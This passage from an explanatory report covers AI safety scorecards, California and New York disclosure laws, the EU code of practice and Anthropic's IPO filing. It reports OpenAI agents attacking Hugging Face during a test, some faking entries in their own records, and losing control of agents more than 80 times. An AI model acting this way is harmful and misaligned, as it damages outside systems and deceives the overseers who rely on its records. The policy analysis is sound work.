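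The choice of indicators doesn't explain every disagreement. Stelling and colleagues put Meta (21%) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%), but the institute's reviewers gave Google DeepMind the better grade for its safety framework. Stelling and colleagues attribute their ranking to Meta's more explicit account of how disasters could happen, and to phrases in Google DeepMind's framework such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The institute's reviewers judged roughly the same things, since the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for this domain, but they read later versions of the frameworks and weighed the evidence differently. The gap between the two companies' percentage scores was also tiny. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, raising two of them from 25% to 50% would add about 0.8 points to a company's score, enough to close the gap.

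Because of this overlap, the scorecards are not independent. When SaferAI and the institute both rank Anthropic's framework first, the second ranking adds less evidence than it seems to.

### How far the graders agree

The two scorers for each answer in the Stanford index agreed 89.4% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. The average company met about 31 indicators before it replied, and two people who each said "yes" at random 31% of the time would agree on

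$$0.31^2 + 0.69^2 \approx 0.57$$

or 57% of answers. The real scorers covered about three quarters of the distance between that and perfect agreement, which is good. Their questions were fairly narrow, though. People can agree on whether a company has published the size of its training data much more easily than on whether it has a credible plan for controlling superintelligence.

The institute's reviewers have to answer the second sort of question, and outsiders can't tell how much they agree because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. A C could be an average of several Cs or of As and Fs. The letter grades also exaggerate small differences. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is 0.02 short of a C+, and the institute's report gives the company a C in its table and a C+ in its text. The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts choose the weights and keeping the grades consistent.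 It could publish the individual grades without names, which would protect the reviewers and show how much they disagreed.

Stelling and colleagues are more open about their reasoning, publishing quotations and an explanation for each of their 780 scores so that a company can see why it lost points. However, they discussed the scores until few disagreements remained, so the final scores don't show how much they first disagreed.

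Who the graders are also matters. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several members of its panel share those concerns. The institute says it chose the panel members for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Their views probably affect the existential safety grades most, since a panel of sceptics might not penalise a company for having no plan to control superintelligence. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped G42, an Abu Dhabi company, write the framework it ranked third.

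Mistral, a French company that came last in the institute's index, told Axios that the approach penalises developers of open models, whose customers can add their own safeguards. The objection is reasonable for some indicators, but it does not explain Mistral's score of 18 in the Stanford index, because that score was for Medium 3, a model that Mistral did not let people download. Wan and colleagues found that developers of open models scored higher on average, though Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all did poorly.

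### Good practice or good paperwork

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may overrate companies that make detailed commitments but don't follow through, and underrate careful companies that publish little. They defend grading the documents anyway, because they chose practices they think companies should describe in public. The institute's reviewers consider benchmark results and reported incidents as well as commitments, but they have to assume that companies' official reports are true.

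A high grade is decent evidence that a company describes its safeguards well, but weak evidence that the safeguards work. Anthropic came first overall in the July grades, which used evidence collected up to June 3. In August it disclosed that contractor chats had run without bioweapon filters and that agents with access to sensitive resources had gone unmonitored. The reviewers could not have known about either problem. They also ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, and in July its agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

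A score can overstate how much a company discloses. Claude Code was the only agent for which Staufer and colleagues found all eight kinds of safety information, but four of those entries refer to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models the agent can run on.

Failing grades are harder to dismiss, because a company that has already tested its models carefully could publish the results with little effort. This applies less to Chinese companies, which may document their compliance for regulators and not for the public. The institute therefore gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese rules to help them judge these companies.

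### Whether companies publish more

Scorecards have led companies to disclose some new information. For the 2024 edition of the Stanford index, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Wan and colleagues also credit the 2025 edition with new disclosures about how companies protect their models from theft. Eight of the 13 companies now publish something on this, whereas an earlier study found nothing from 11 of 16 companies.

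In 2025, the seven companies that submitted reports averaged 54 points, while the six that did not averaged 25. Some of that difference must come from the effort of compiling a report, but companies with more to show are probably also more eager to take part.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He has an interest in saying so, and Axios reported no example of a changed policy. Five of the nine companies answered the 2026 survey. xAI did not, for the first time since the first edition. The institute publishes the answers in full, so companies disclose information by responding. The reviewers noted that only OpenAI had explained how its outside testing related to internal deployment. OpenAI said the testing finished after "some period of broad internal use".

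Staufer and colleagues had less success. They gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, and only 23% replied in any form.

### No points for safety budgets or forecasts

The Stanford index, the institute's index and the AI Agent Index together have 182 indicators and fields. None covers how many people, how much money or how much computing power a company devotes to its own safety research, or when it expects AI to reach a given level of capability. Stelling and colleagues grade only safety frameworks, so publishing a safety budget or a forecast outside its framework would not improve a company's place in their ranking.

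A few indicators come close. The institute looks at companies' published safety research and their support for outside researchers, and its survey has nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams. The Stanford index has an indicator for whether a company discloses how it divides computing power among the teams that build and release a model. IBM, Writer and DeepSeek met it, while Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI did not. Another indicator is for disclosing an organisation chart, which only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer did.

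The item closest to a forecast is the Stanford index's indicator for a roadmap of upcoming models, features or products, which nine of the 13 companies met. A company could earn that point by announcing its next product, without saying when it expects AI to replace its researchers. If OpenAI had kept its promise to give the Superalignment team 20% of its computing power, and published figures to prove it, it might have gained only one point out of 100 in the index.

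## Disclosure rules in force in the United States and the European Union

California has required some disclosure from AI companies since January 1, 2026, and New York will from January 1, 2027. Most leading developers have also signed an EU code of practice under which they give European regulators much more information than they publish. The US government sees some models before release, on terms it has not made public.

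No American disclosure law requires companies to report how much safety research they do or when they expect more capable AI. Signatories of the EU code have to estimate when their models will reach a new level of danger, which is probably the closest thing to a compulsory timeline disclosure.

### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) created the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Center Forward (2026), it was the most comprehensive AI regulation in any US state at the time.

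Under the act, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| Document | Who must produce it | Who receives it | Deadline |
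|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | The public | Yearly review; material changes published with reasons within 30 days |
| Basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses | All frontier developers | The public | By release |
| Summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Large developers | The public | By release |
| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the company sets |
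| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |

The safety framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including setting danger thresholds, using outside assessors, protecting unreleased models from theft, and managing the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. The company decides what to promise on each subject, but it must comply with its own framework, so promises that used to be voluntary become enforceable once published.

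The documents the act requires at release can be part of a system card, and they can be much shorter than the system cards Anthropic publishes now. The act requires summaries of results, so a company could comply without publishing any test scores. It requires no public document for a model that stays inside the company, because it defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Anthropic disclosed Model 2, its strongest internal model, in a risk report that California does not require. If Model 2 was over the compute threshold, the act would have required only a confidential summary of any risk assessment covering its internal use.

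Companies may redact their published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The act does not require them to show that text to anyone, though the attorney general could presumably demand it in an investigation. The redaction rule covers only documents that companies publish to comply with the act, so it would probably not apply to METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which METR published and no law required.

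The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from frontier models, and it bars large developers from misleading people about whether they are following their frameworks. It exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exception would probably protect Anthropic's public claim in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, since the claim matched the company's private central estimate. A company can apparently leave out how close a judgment was without breaking this rule.

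Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic was reportedly approaching $45 billion in annualised revenue in May, a rate at which it would take in $1 million about every 12 minutes. Fines for several violations would add up, and a company could lose customers if a court found that it had lied about safety, but the fine alone is unlikely to change any company's plans. The penalty clause also applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that failed to report an incident would break the act but face no penalty under it.

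### What counts as a critical safety incident

California's definition of an incident is so narrow that it may exclude most of what went wrong in 2026. A company has to report four kinds of event:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
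- A company loses control of a frontier model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The attack on Hugging Face in July does not clearly fit any of these categories. Nobody appears to have been hurt, and a catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The last category comes closest, because some of the agents had faked entries in their records. Although the agents were in a test, it was a test of hacking and was not designed to provoke deception. OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that faking on this small scale had not "materially increased" catastrophic risk, though others could just as reasonably disagree.

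The 15 days begin only when the company discovers a qualifying event. Anthropic took about three months to notice the earliest of the break-ins it reported in July. A company with poor monitoring therefore gets more time to report an incident, and doesn't have to report one it never notices. If the company discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

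### The first year

Outsiders do not know how many incident reports or internal-risk summaries companies have filed, because the act exempts both from California's public records law. Officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymised totals.

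The best-known accusations of non-compliance concern OpenAI, and the first came within six weeks of the act taking effect. Fortune (2026) reported that in February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking the act by not following its own framework when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing state law but did not announce a case.

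This dispute points to a weakness in making companies follow rules they write themselves. A company can more easily break a precise framework than a vague one, whose meaning it can argue about, so the legally safest choice is to promise less. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that several companies had weakened their promises to pause, though competition is at least as likely an explanation as the law.

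In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI again, over its Astra models. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one for loss of control, and had not done so. If the claim is right and OpenAI promised the loss-of-control assessment in its framework, it would be hard to defend either keeping the assessment private or never making one.

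In August, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into the attack on Hugging Face, and on September 29 he served a subpoena on OpenAI, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His office was also monitoring whether the rest of the industry was complying with California law.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November, accusing it of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The suit also alleges that the company stonewalled the state's investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, CyberScoop, 2026).

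The caption of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws instead of SB 53. One likely reason is that Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it tests models, and SB 53 only allows fines when companies break its disclosure rules. Another likely reason is that the older laws do not depend on how much computing power went into a model or whether the attack met the definition of a critical safety incident.

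By October 20, OpenAI had published 21 cases of its agents misbehaving. In the complaint, California Attorney General Bonta says the company recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a number that had not been public. The two counts may use different definitions, and some of the 80 may have been trivial, but the gap is large enough to suggest that OpenAI published only some of its cases. Bonta got the higher number through an investigation, and he still accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of every incident. He says it answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. No court has yet tested these allegations.

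### Trust, and how much verification

California's approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which was written for the governor and based its recommendations on "trust but verify". Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to produce the evidence they need to choose better rules later. Companies know the most about their models, so they design the safeguards and disclose the evidence, and public officials check the companies' claims.

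SB 53 relies much more on trusting companies' disclosures than on verifying them. The act does not allow inspectors to enter a company or demand a model for testing. Companies must describe how they approach outside assessment, but they do not have to hire an assessor. The main checks are employees, whom the act partly protects when they report problems, and the attorney general, who can sue afterwards.

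A criticism from Stanford is that the law makes companies disclose only their intentions. That is fair for frameworks, which are plans, but less fair for incident reports and summaries of test results, which describe past events. The bigger problem with those reports and summaries is that companies write them and the state has no routine way to check their accuracy.

Ziosi and colleagues also think the law needs to go further. They want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure that officials get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. One of the report's writers has since joined the state's Office of Emergency Services. Another has joined Anthropic and a member of its advisory group is now at OpenAI, both companies that the law regulates.

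### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has the same definitions of a frontier model, a large developer and a critical safety incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies most of California's disclosure duties word for word. It differs mainly in giving officials more power:

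| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Framework must describe | How the company "approaches" each subject | "In detail" how it "handles" each subject |
| Incident deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company determines, or has enough facts to reasonably believe, that one has occurred |
| Changing the three-month schedule for internal-risk summaries | The company tells the state | The state has to agree |
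| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Registration and fees | None | Large developers register and pay for the state's oversight |
| First yearly report on incidents | 2027 | 2028 |

The "reasonably believe" wording partly closes the gap in California's incident rule, because a company can't delay the deadline by waiting until it is certain an incident occurred. It doesn't address companies that fail to look for incidents.

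Registration gives New York a simple way to find out which developers its rules cover. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Each developer has to name its contacts and, if privately held, everyone who owns at least 5% of it. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, which is very small for a company of this size, but the state will publish a list of registered companies, so the public will be able to see which are missing.

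The most important difference may turn out to be that officials can write new rules. The New York State Senate authorised the new office to consider requiring companies to report more, such as what they learned after an incident. In principle, the office could ask for details of internal deployment or research automation without another law, if it decided this would help safety and transparency.

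To prepare for the RAISE Act, New York's Department of Financial Services, which houses the office, opened a registration portal on November 10, and Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated enforcement unit a week later, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). James had chosen a leader for the unit but was still hiring staff. Also on November 10, Hochul launched a research centre where more than 80 scientists will test advanced AI systems, according to SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026). "The stakes are too high to simply take AI companies at their word," she said. The centre could provide some of the verification that California lacks, but the amending bill does not require companies to give it their unreleased models, so it may be limited to testing publicly available ones.

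Illinois has adopted a framework similar to California's, according to Ziosi and colleagues. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists Illinois's S.B. 315 and the California and New York measures as signs of an emerging consensus that developers should implement and publish safety frameworks. If more states follow, each may receive confidential reports that the others never see. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states share the reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

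### A threshold that most new Claude models fall below

Both state laws use a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, which legislators meant to cover the most dangerous models and exempt smaller companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that, by outside estimates, only a few models exceeded the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. It expected the other major companies to exceed it soon, but warned that better methods might let companies train riskier models with less computing power.

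On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

Anthropic probably still counts as a frontier developer. A company needs to have trained, or started training, only one model above the threshold, and "most" suggests that Anthropic has at least one. But nearly all the duties in the California Legislature's text apply to particular frontier models. The result for a large developer that has one model above the threshold and another below it is roughly this:

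| Duty in California | Model above 10²⁶ | Model below 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Cover it in a published framework | Yes | No |
| Publish risk summaries at release | Yes | No |
| Send summaries of risk from internal use | Yes | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Encouraged |
| Avoid misleading statements about its catastrophic risk | Yes | Not clearly |
| Protect safety staff who report dangers | Yes | Yes |

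So the company-level duties still apply, but they may not cover the models that customers use. Anthropic could keep a framework for one large model and legally release a more capable one without a system card. There is no sign that it intends to, and it has published long system cards for its recent models. But the law should still require disclosure if a company stops cooperating, since that is the only time the law matters.

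A company might also bring its smaller models under the act by accident. Large developers have to comply with their own frameworks, and a framework may cover every model the company makes. A court would then have to decide whether failing to follow the framework for a smaller model counts as a violation. The text supports either answer, because the framework has to apply to frontier models but the act's definition of a framework does not limit it to them.

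The compute counted toward the act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations includes both the original training run and later work on the same model. If a company uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 4 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model is covered, even though neither stage reaches the threshold alone. The act does not mention compute used on failed experiments, or on running a larger model to write training data for a smaller one. If neither counts, a company could use far more than 10²⁶ operations to produce a model that falls below the threshold.

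Rising efficiency makes any fixed threshold less useful over time. If training methods become *g* times as efficient each year, then after *t* years a company can match a model that once needed 10²⁶ operations with only

$$C(t) = \frac{10^{26}}{g^{t}}$$

With a threefold gain each year, the number falls to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years. At that rate, a threshold ten times lower would stay useful for only about two more years, and it would also cover smaller companies whose models are well behind the frontier.

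Outsiders also cannot easily check whether a model meets the act's threshold. If their estimates were typically too high, they may have believed that the act covered Claude models that it did not. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to change the definitions. The legislature told it to consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered. The department can only recommend, so the threshold will stay the same until legislators vote to change it.

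### What the federal government sees

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order said it was not intended to require licences. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, called the result a de facto licensing system.

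A company that has watched the government take a rival's models off the market may therefore feel it has little choice about joining the voluntary framework. Outsiders cannot judge how voluntary it is because its terms remain unpublished. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework. The public does not know which tests officials run, what happens when a model does badly, or whether a company can refuse to take part.

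There are good reasons to keep some of this secret, since details of how officials test whether AI models can help build biological weapons could be useful to someone trying to build one. But a government can publish its procedure, including who decides, on what grounds and within how many days, without revealing any test questions. Publishing it would also help companies plan their releases and object if officials treated a rival more leniently.

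Giving federal officials access to a model does not trigger disclosure under California's law either, because providing a model mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment. Officials could test a model for a month before its developer had to publish anything about it. If they persuaded the company to use the model only internally, the public might never hear of it.

### The EU code and its timeline estimates

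Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold of 10²⁶. The European Commission can also designate models trained with less compute, so it can cover efficient but dangerous ones.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply with the EU AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, objecting that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the act. The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it must show in some other way that it complies with the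 act.

Signatories send most of their information to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models:

| Information | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Full text, within five business days of the company confirming it | A summary, if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Report on a model's risks and safeguards | Full text, normally by release | A summary, on the same condition |
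| Serious incidents | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Nothing required |
| Computing power used in training | Yes, on request | Nothing required |
| Overview of training data | Yes | Yes |

The AI Office receives full documents, while California's emergency office receives summaries. The EU code's incident rules also fit the events of 2026 better, because they explicitly mention cyberattacks and give companies five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches. The Hugging Face attack might still have fallen outside the rules, because the duties mostly cover models on the European market and nearly all the attacking agents ran on an internal model.

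Under the code's first safety commitment, which covers what a framework has to contain, each signatory divides a systemic risk into tiers defined by measurable model capabilities. It then estimates when it reasonably expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company may draw on surveys and on forecasts made with other developers. It must also explain its assumptions and uncertainty.

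On paper, this forecast is easier to check than almost anything executives have said in public, because the tier defines a capability and the company's later model reports help show when the company reached it. If companies gave probabilities, the AI Office could calculate their Brier scores and learn whose forecasts to trust.

The commitment also applies when a model reaches the top tier of a company's scale, as OpenAI's Astra did for cybersecurity. The code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, so OpenAI would apparently have to define a more dangerous tier and estimate when its models will reach it.

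But the companies define the tiers themselves. One with a few very broad tiers could truthfully report that it expects to stay in its current tier for years, even as its models become much more capable. The code also lets companies give a range of dates without probabilities, and an answer such as "between 2027 and 2035" would tell the AI Office very little. The tiers also measure danger rather than general ability. Companies have to consider four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. A forecast of when AI will replace a company's own researchers could therefore appear only indirectly, as part of the loss-of-control risk.

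The AI Act, as adopted, let the Commission begin enforcing these duties in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $45 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.35 billion, or 1,350 times California's maximum for one violation.

Readers outside the AI Office may never see the estimates, because companies can remove commercially sensitive material from the summaries they publish. The expected date of a dangerous new capability would likely count as commercially sensitive. A company could tell the AI Office that it expects to reach its next tier within six months and leave the date out of everything it publishes.

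## Stock market filings

A company that sells shares to the public has to give every buyer the same information, whereas the EU's AI Office may receive forecasts that nobody else sees. On November 18, 2026, Anthropic (2026) priced its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on the stock market, at $83 a share. Anthropic and some existing shareholders offered 980 million shares, worth about $81 billion. In the paperwork for the sale, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research.

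### What a company owes the people who buy its shares

A private company raises money from a limited group of investors, who can ask their own questions before investing. It must not defraud them, but it does not have to publish regular reports. A company that wants to sell shares to the public has to file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. Most of an S-1 is the prospectus, which describes the company's business, finances, management and risks. After the sale, the company files annual reports (10-Ks), quarterly reports (10-Qs) and short notices of important events (8-Ks).

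The SEC's staff read a prospectus and can ask for changes, but they do not vouch for it. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has the standard warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

Companies have to disclose material facts. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For an event that might not happen, US courts consider both its probability and its size. A 2% chance of losing $10 billion is an average loss of $200 million, so it would probably matter more to investors than a 50% chance of losing $50 million, which is an average loss of $25 million.

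Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement contained a false statement of material fact when it took effect, or left out a material fact that buyers needed to avoid being misled. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, and the company cannot defend itself by showing that it was careful. Damages depend on how far the shares fall below the offering price. If Anthropic's shares fell from $83 to $63 because the public learned something the company should have disclosed, it could owe up to $20 a share. That would be $19.6 billion if every share in the offering qualified, compared with a maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation of California's AI disclosure law.

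Once a company's shares trade publicly, investors can also sue over a misleading claim it makes outside its filings, such as in a system card or an interview, although they have to show that the company knew the claim was misleading or was reckless about it.

### Forecasts in an IPO

Companies that are already public can make forecasts with less legal risk. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects a forecast if the company labels it as one and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the people suing cannot prove that the company knew it was false. Alphabet can use this protection for a forecast in an annual report. Congress excluded IPOs, so Anthropic will be able to use it for future reports but not for its IPO prospectus.

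Anthropic still had some protection. Courts often reject lawsuits over forecasts that came with specific warnings, and a sincere opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong. But the Supreme Court held in 2015 that an opinion in a registration statement can mislead if the company leaves out facts about its basis that buyers would expect to know. If Anthropic had repeated in its prospectus that it expected powerful AI by early 2027, but its own researchers had privately concluded that 2029 was more likely, leaving that out might have made the forecast misleading, so it is safer for a company to give no date.

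By contrast, the law gives companies a reason to disclose what they already know. Omitting a material fact can be as expensive as misstating one, so a company that has reached an important conclusion about its own research may find it safer to disclose it.

### Anthropic's filing, in three versions

Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026). Huxiu, a Chinese business site, counted nine risk factors about safety, six of them about AI itself, including weapons development, cyberattacks, autonomous behaviour and recursive self-improvement.

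Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. By his reading, Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and the company warned that it would lose to its rivals without it. Investors would therefore see AI research automation described as both a source of profit and a risk.

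Anthropic changed its wording on research automation as its share sale approached. On October 26, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. A week later, it added in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it had already failed to notice one in time. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) identified the change by comparing the versions. Companies have a good reason to make this kind of correction, because a federal appeals court has let investors sue Alphabet and Facebook for describing something that had already happened as a mere possibility.

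Anthropic also wrote in that amendment that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. On November 10, it announced in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than what it had observed from current models. It also removed a line saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

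Five days before the amendment, METR had published its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast. Two days after the amendment, Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so people who followed only the company's safety publications could easily have missed the news. The SEC normally publishes its letters to a company no sooner than 20 business days after it finishes a review, so outsiders may soon learn whether its staff asked for any of these changes.

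### What the threshold means

The threshold comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic last revised in July. An Anthropic model could meet it by being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic does not think its models are close to that.

Anthropic can also meet the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, meaning as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two. According to Zinner, the company compares the new pace with both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, though some of it can come from extra staff or chips. The trend, if it continued, must also be likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

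The day before the second amendment, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not believe the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the system card is about one model, while the filing is about the direction of the company's research.

It makes sense to count expectations because benchmarks show faster progress only after a company has done the research behind it, so a company that waits for them will act late. But expectations are harder to check. METR could examine the acceleration that had already happened, but Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's public assessment. In the filing, Anthropic did not name the future models it had in mind or say how large a speed-up it expected from them, or when.

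Meeting the threshold does not commit Anthropic to slowing down. Its policy calls for recording critical AI development work and using AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. Anthropic also plans to do ambitious security research and to test its models' alignment systematically. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own. It told investors it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold.

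### New numbers about money

The new figures in the filing were mostly financial. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the filing's first amendment listed third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, an operating loss of $567 million and $895.4 billion in commitments for computing power. Mowshowitz had put the commitments at roughly $800 billion after reading the original version.

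Some of these numbers could help outsiders estimate a safety budget. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent 48% of it, or about $7.8 billion, on computing power and infrastructure, according to Huxiu. If safety teams had used 1% of that computing power, it would have cost $78 million; at 20%, it would have cost $1.6 billion. US accounting rules require companies to report their total spending on research and development, but not how much of it goes to safety, so a company can comply without disclosing the percentage needed for this estimate.

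Anthropic also had to explain who controls it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally choose a majority of the directors, while a company set up by the founders holds 50.1% of the shareholder votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which matters to anyone relying on it to stop an unsafe release.

### OpenAI, SpaceX and the older public companies

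OpenAI confidentially submitted draft IPO paperwork to the SEC in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). In September it ruled out an IPO in 2026, and Altman cited safety risks, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). It now plans to go public in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

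OpenAI's draft will become public if the company goes ahead with its IPO. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company must publish its S-1 and every confidential draft at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. The same rule applied to the draft that Anthropic (2026) submitted on June 1, so readers can compare the disclosures the company planned then with those it made in the autumn.

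A company's stock market filing can disclose part of a customer's private business. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had filed by early June. Smalera (2026) noted in *Anthropic's S-1* that SpaceX's filing revealed an Anthropic contract for xAI's computing power, reportedly worth $1.25 billion a month, before Anthropic had published a filing of its own.

In recent annual reports, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have given very similar warnings that their AI could produce harmful or inaccurate output, lead to lawsuits and regulation, and damage their reputations. Alphabet reports the cost of developing its general AI models together with various corporate expenses, so readers can't work out how much Google DeepMind spends, either in total or on safety.

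A loss that is material to a small company may not be material to a large one, so if two companies had the same accident, only the smaller one might have to tell investors. A $500 million loss would be about 3% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue but less than 0.5% of Alphabet's, which is more than $100 billion a quarter.

### A proposal modelled on cybersecurity

In 2023 the SEC began requiring public companies to report material cybersecurity incidents on an 8-K within four business days, and to describe each year how they manage cyber risk. Strauss, O’Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, proposed doing the same for AI. They think that the cyber rule, together with strong enforcement, has made reports of incidents much more timely and easier to compare. Their plan has five parts:

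- The SEC would publish guidance on which AI events and risks are material, such as major outages or important changes to safety guardrails.
- Companies would report material AI incidents under a new item on the 8-K.
- Annual reports would have a section on how the company uses AI, who oversees it, how it tests its systems, and which suppliers it depends on.
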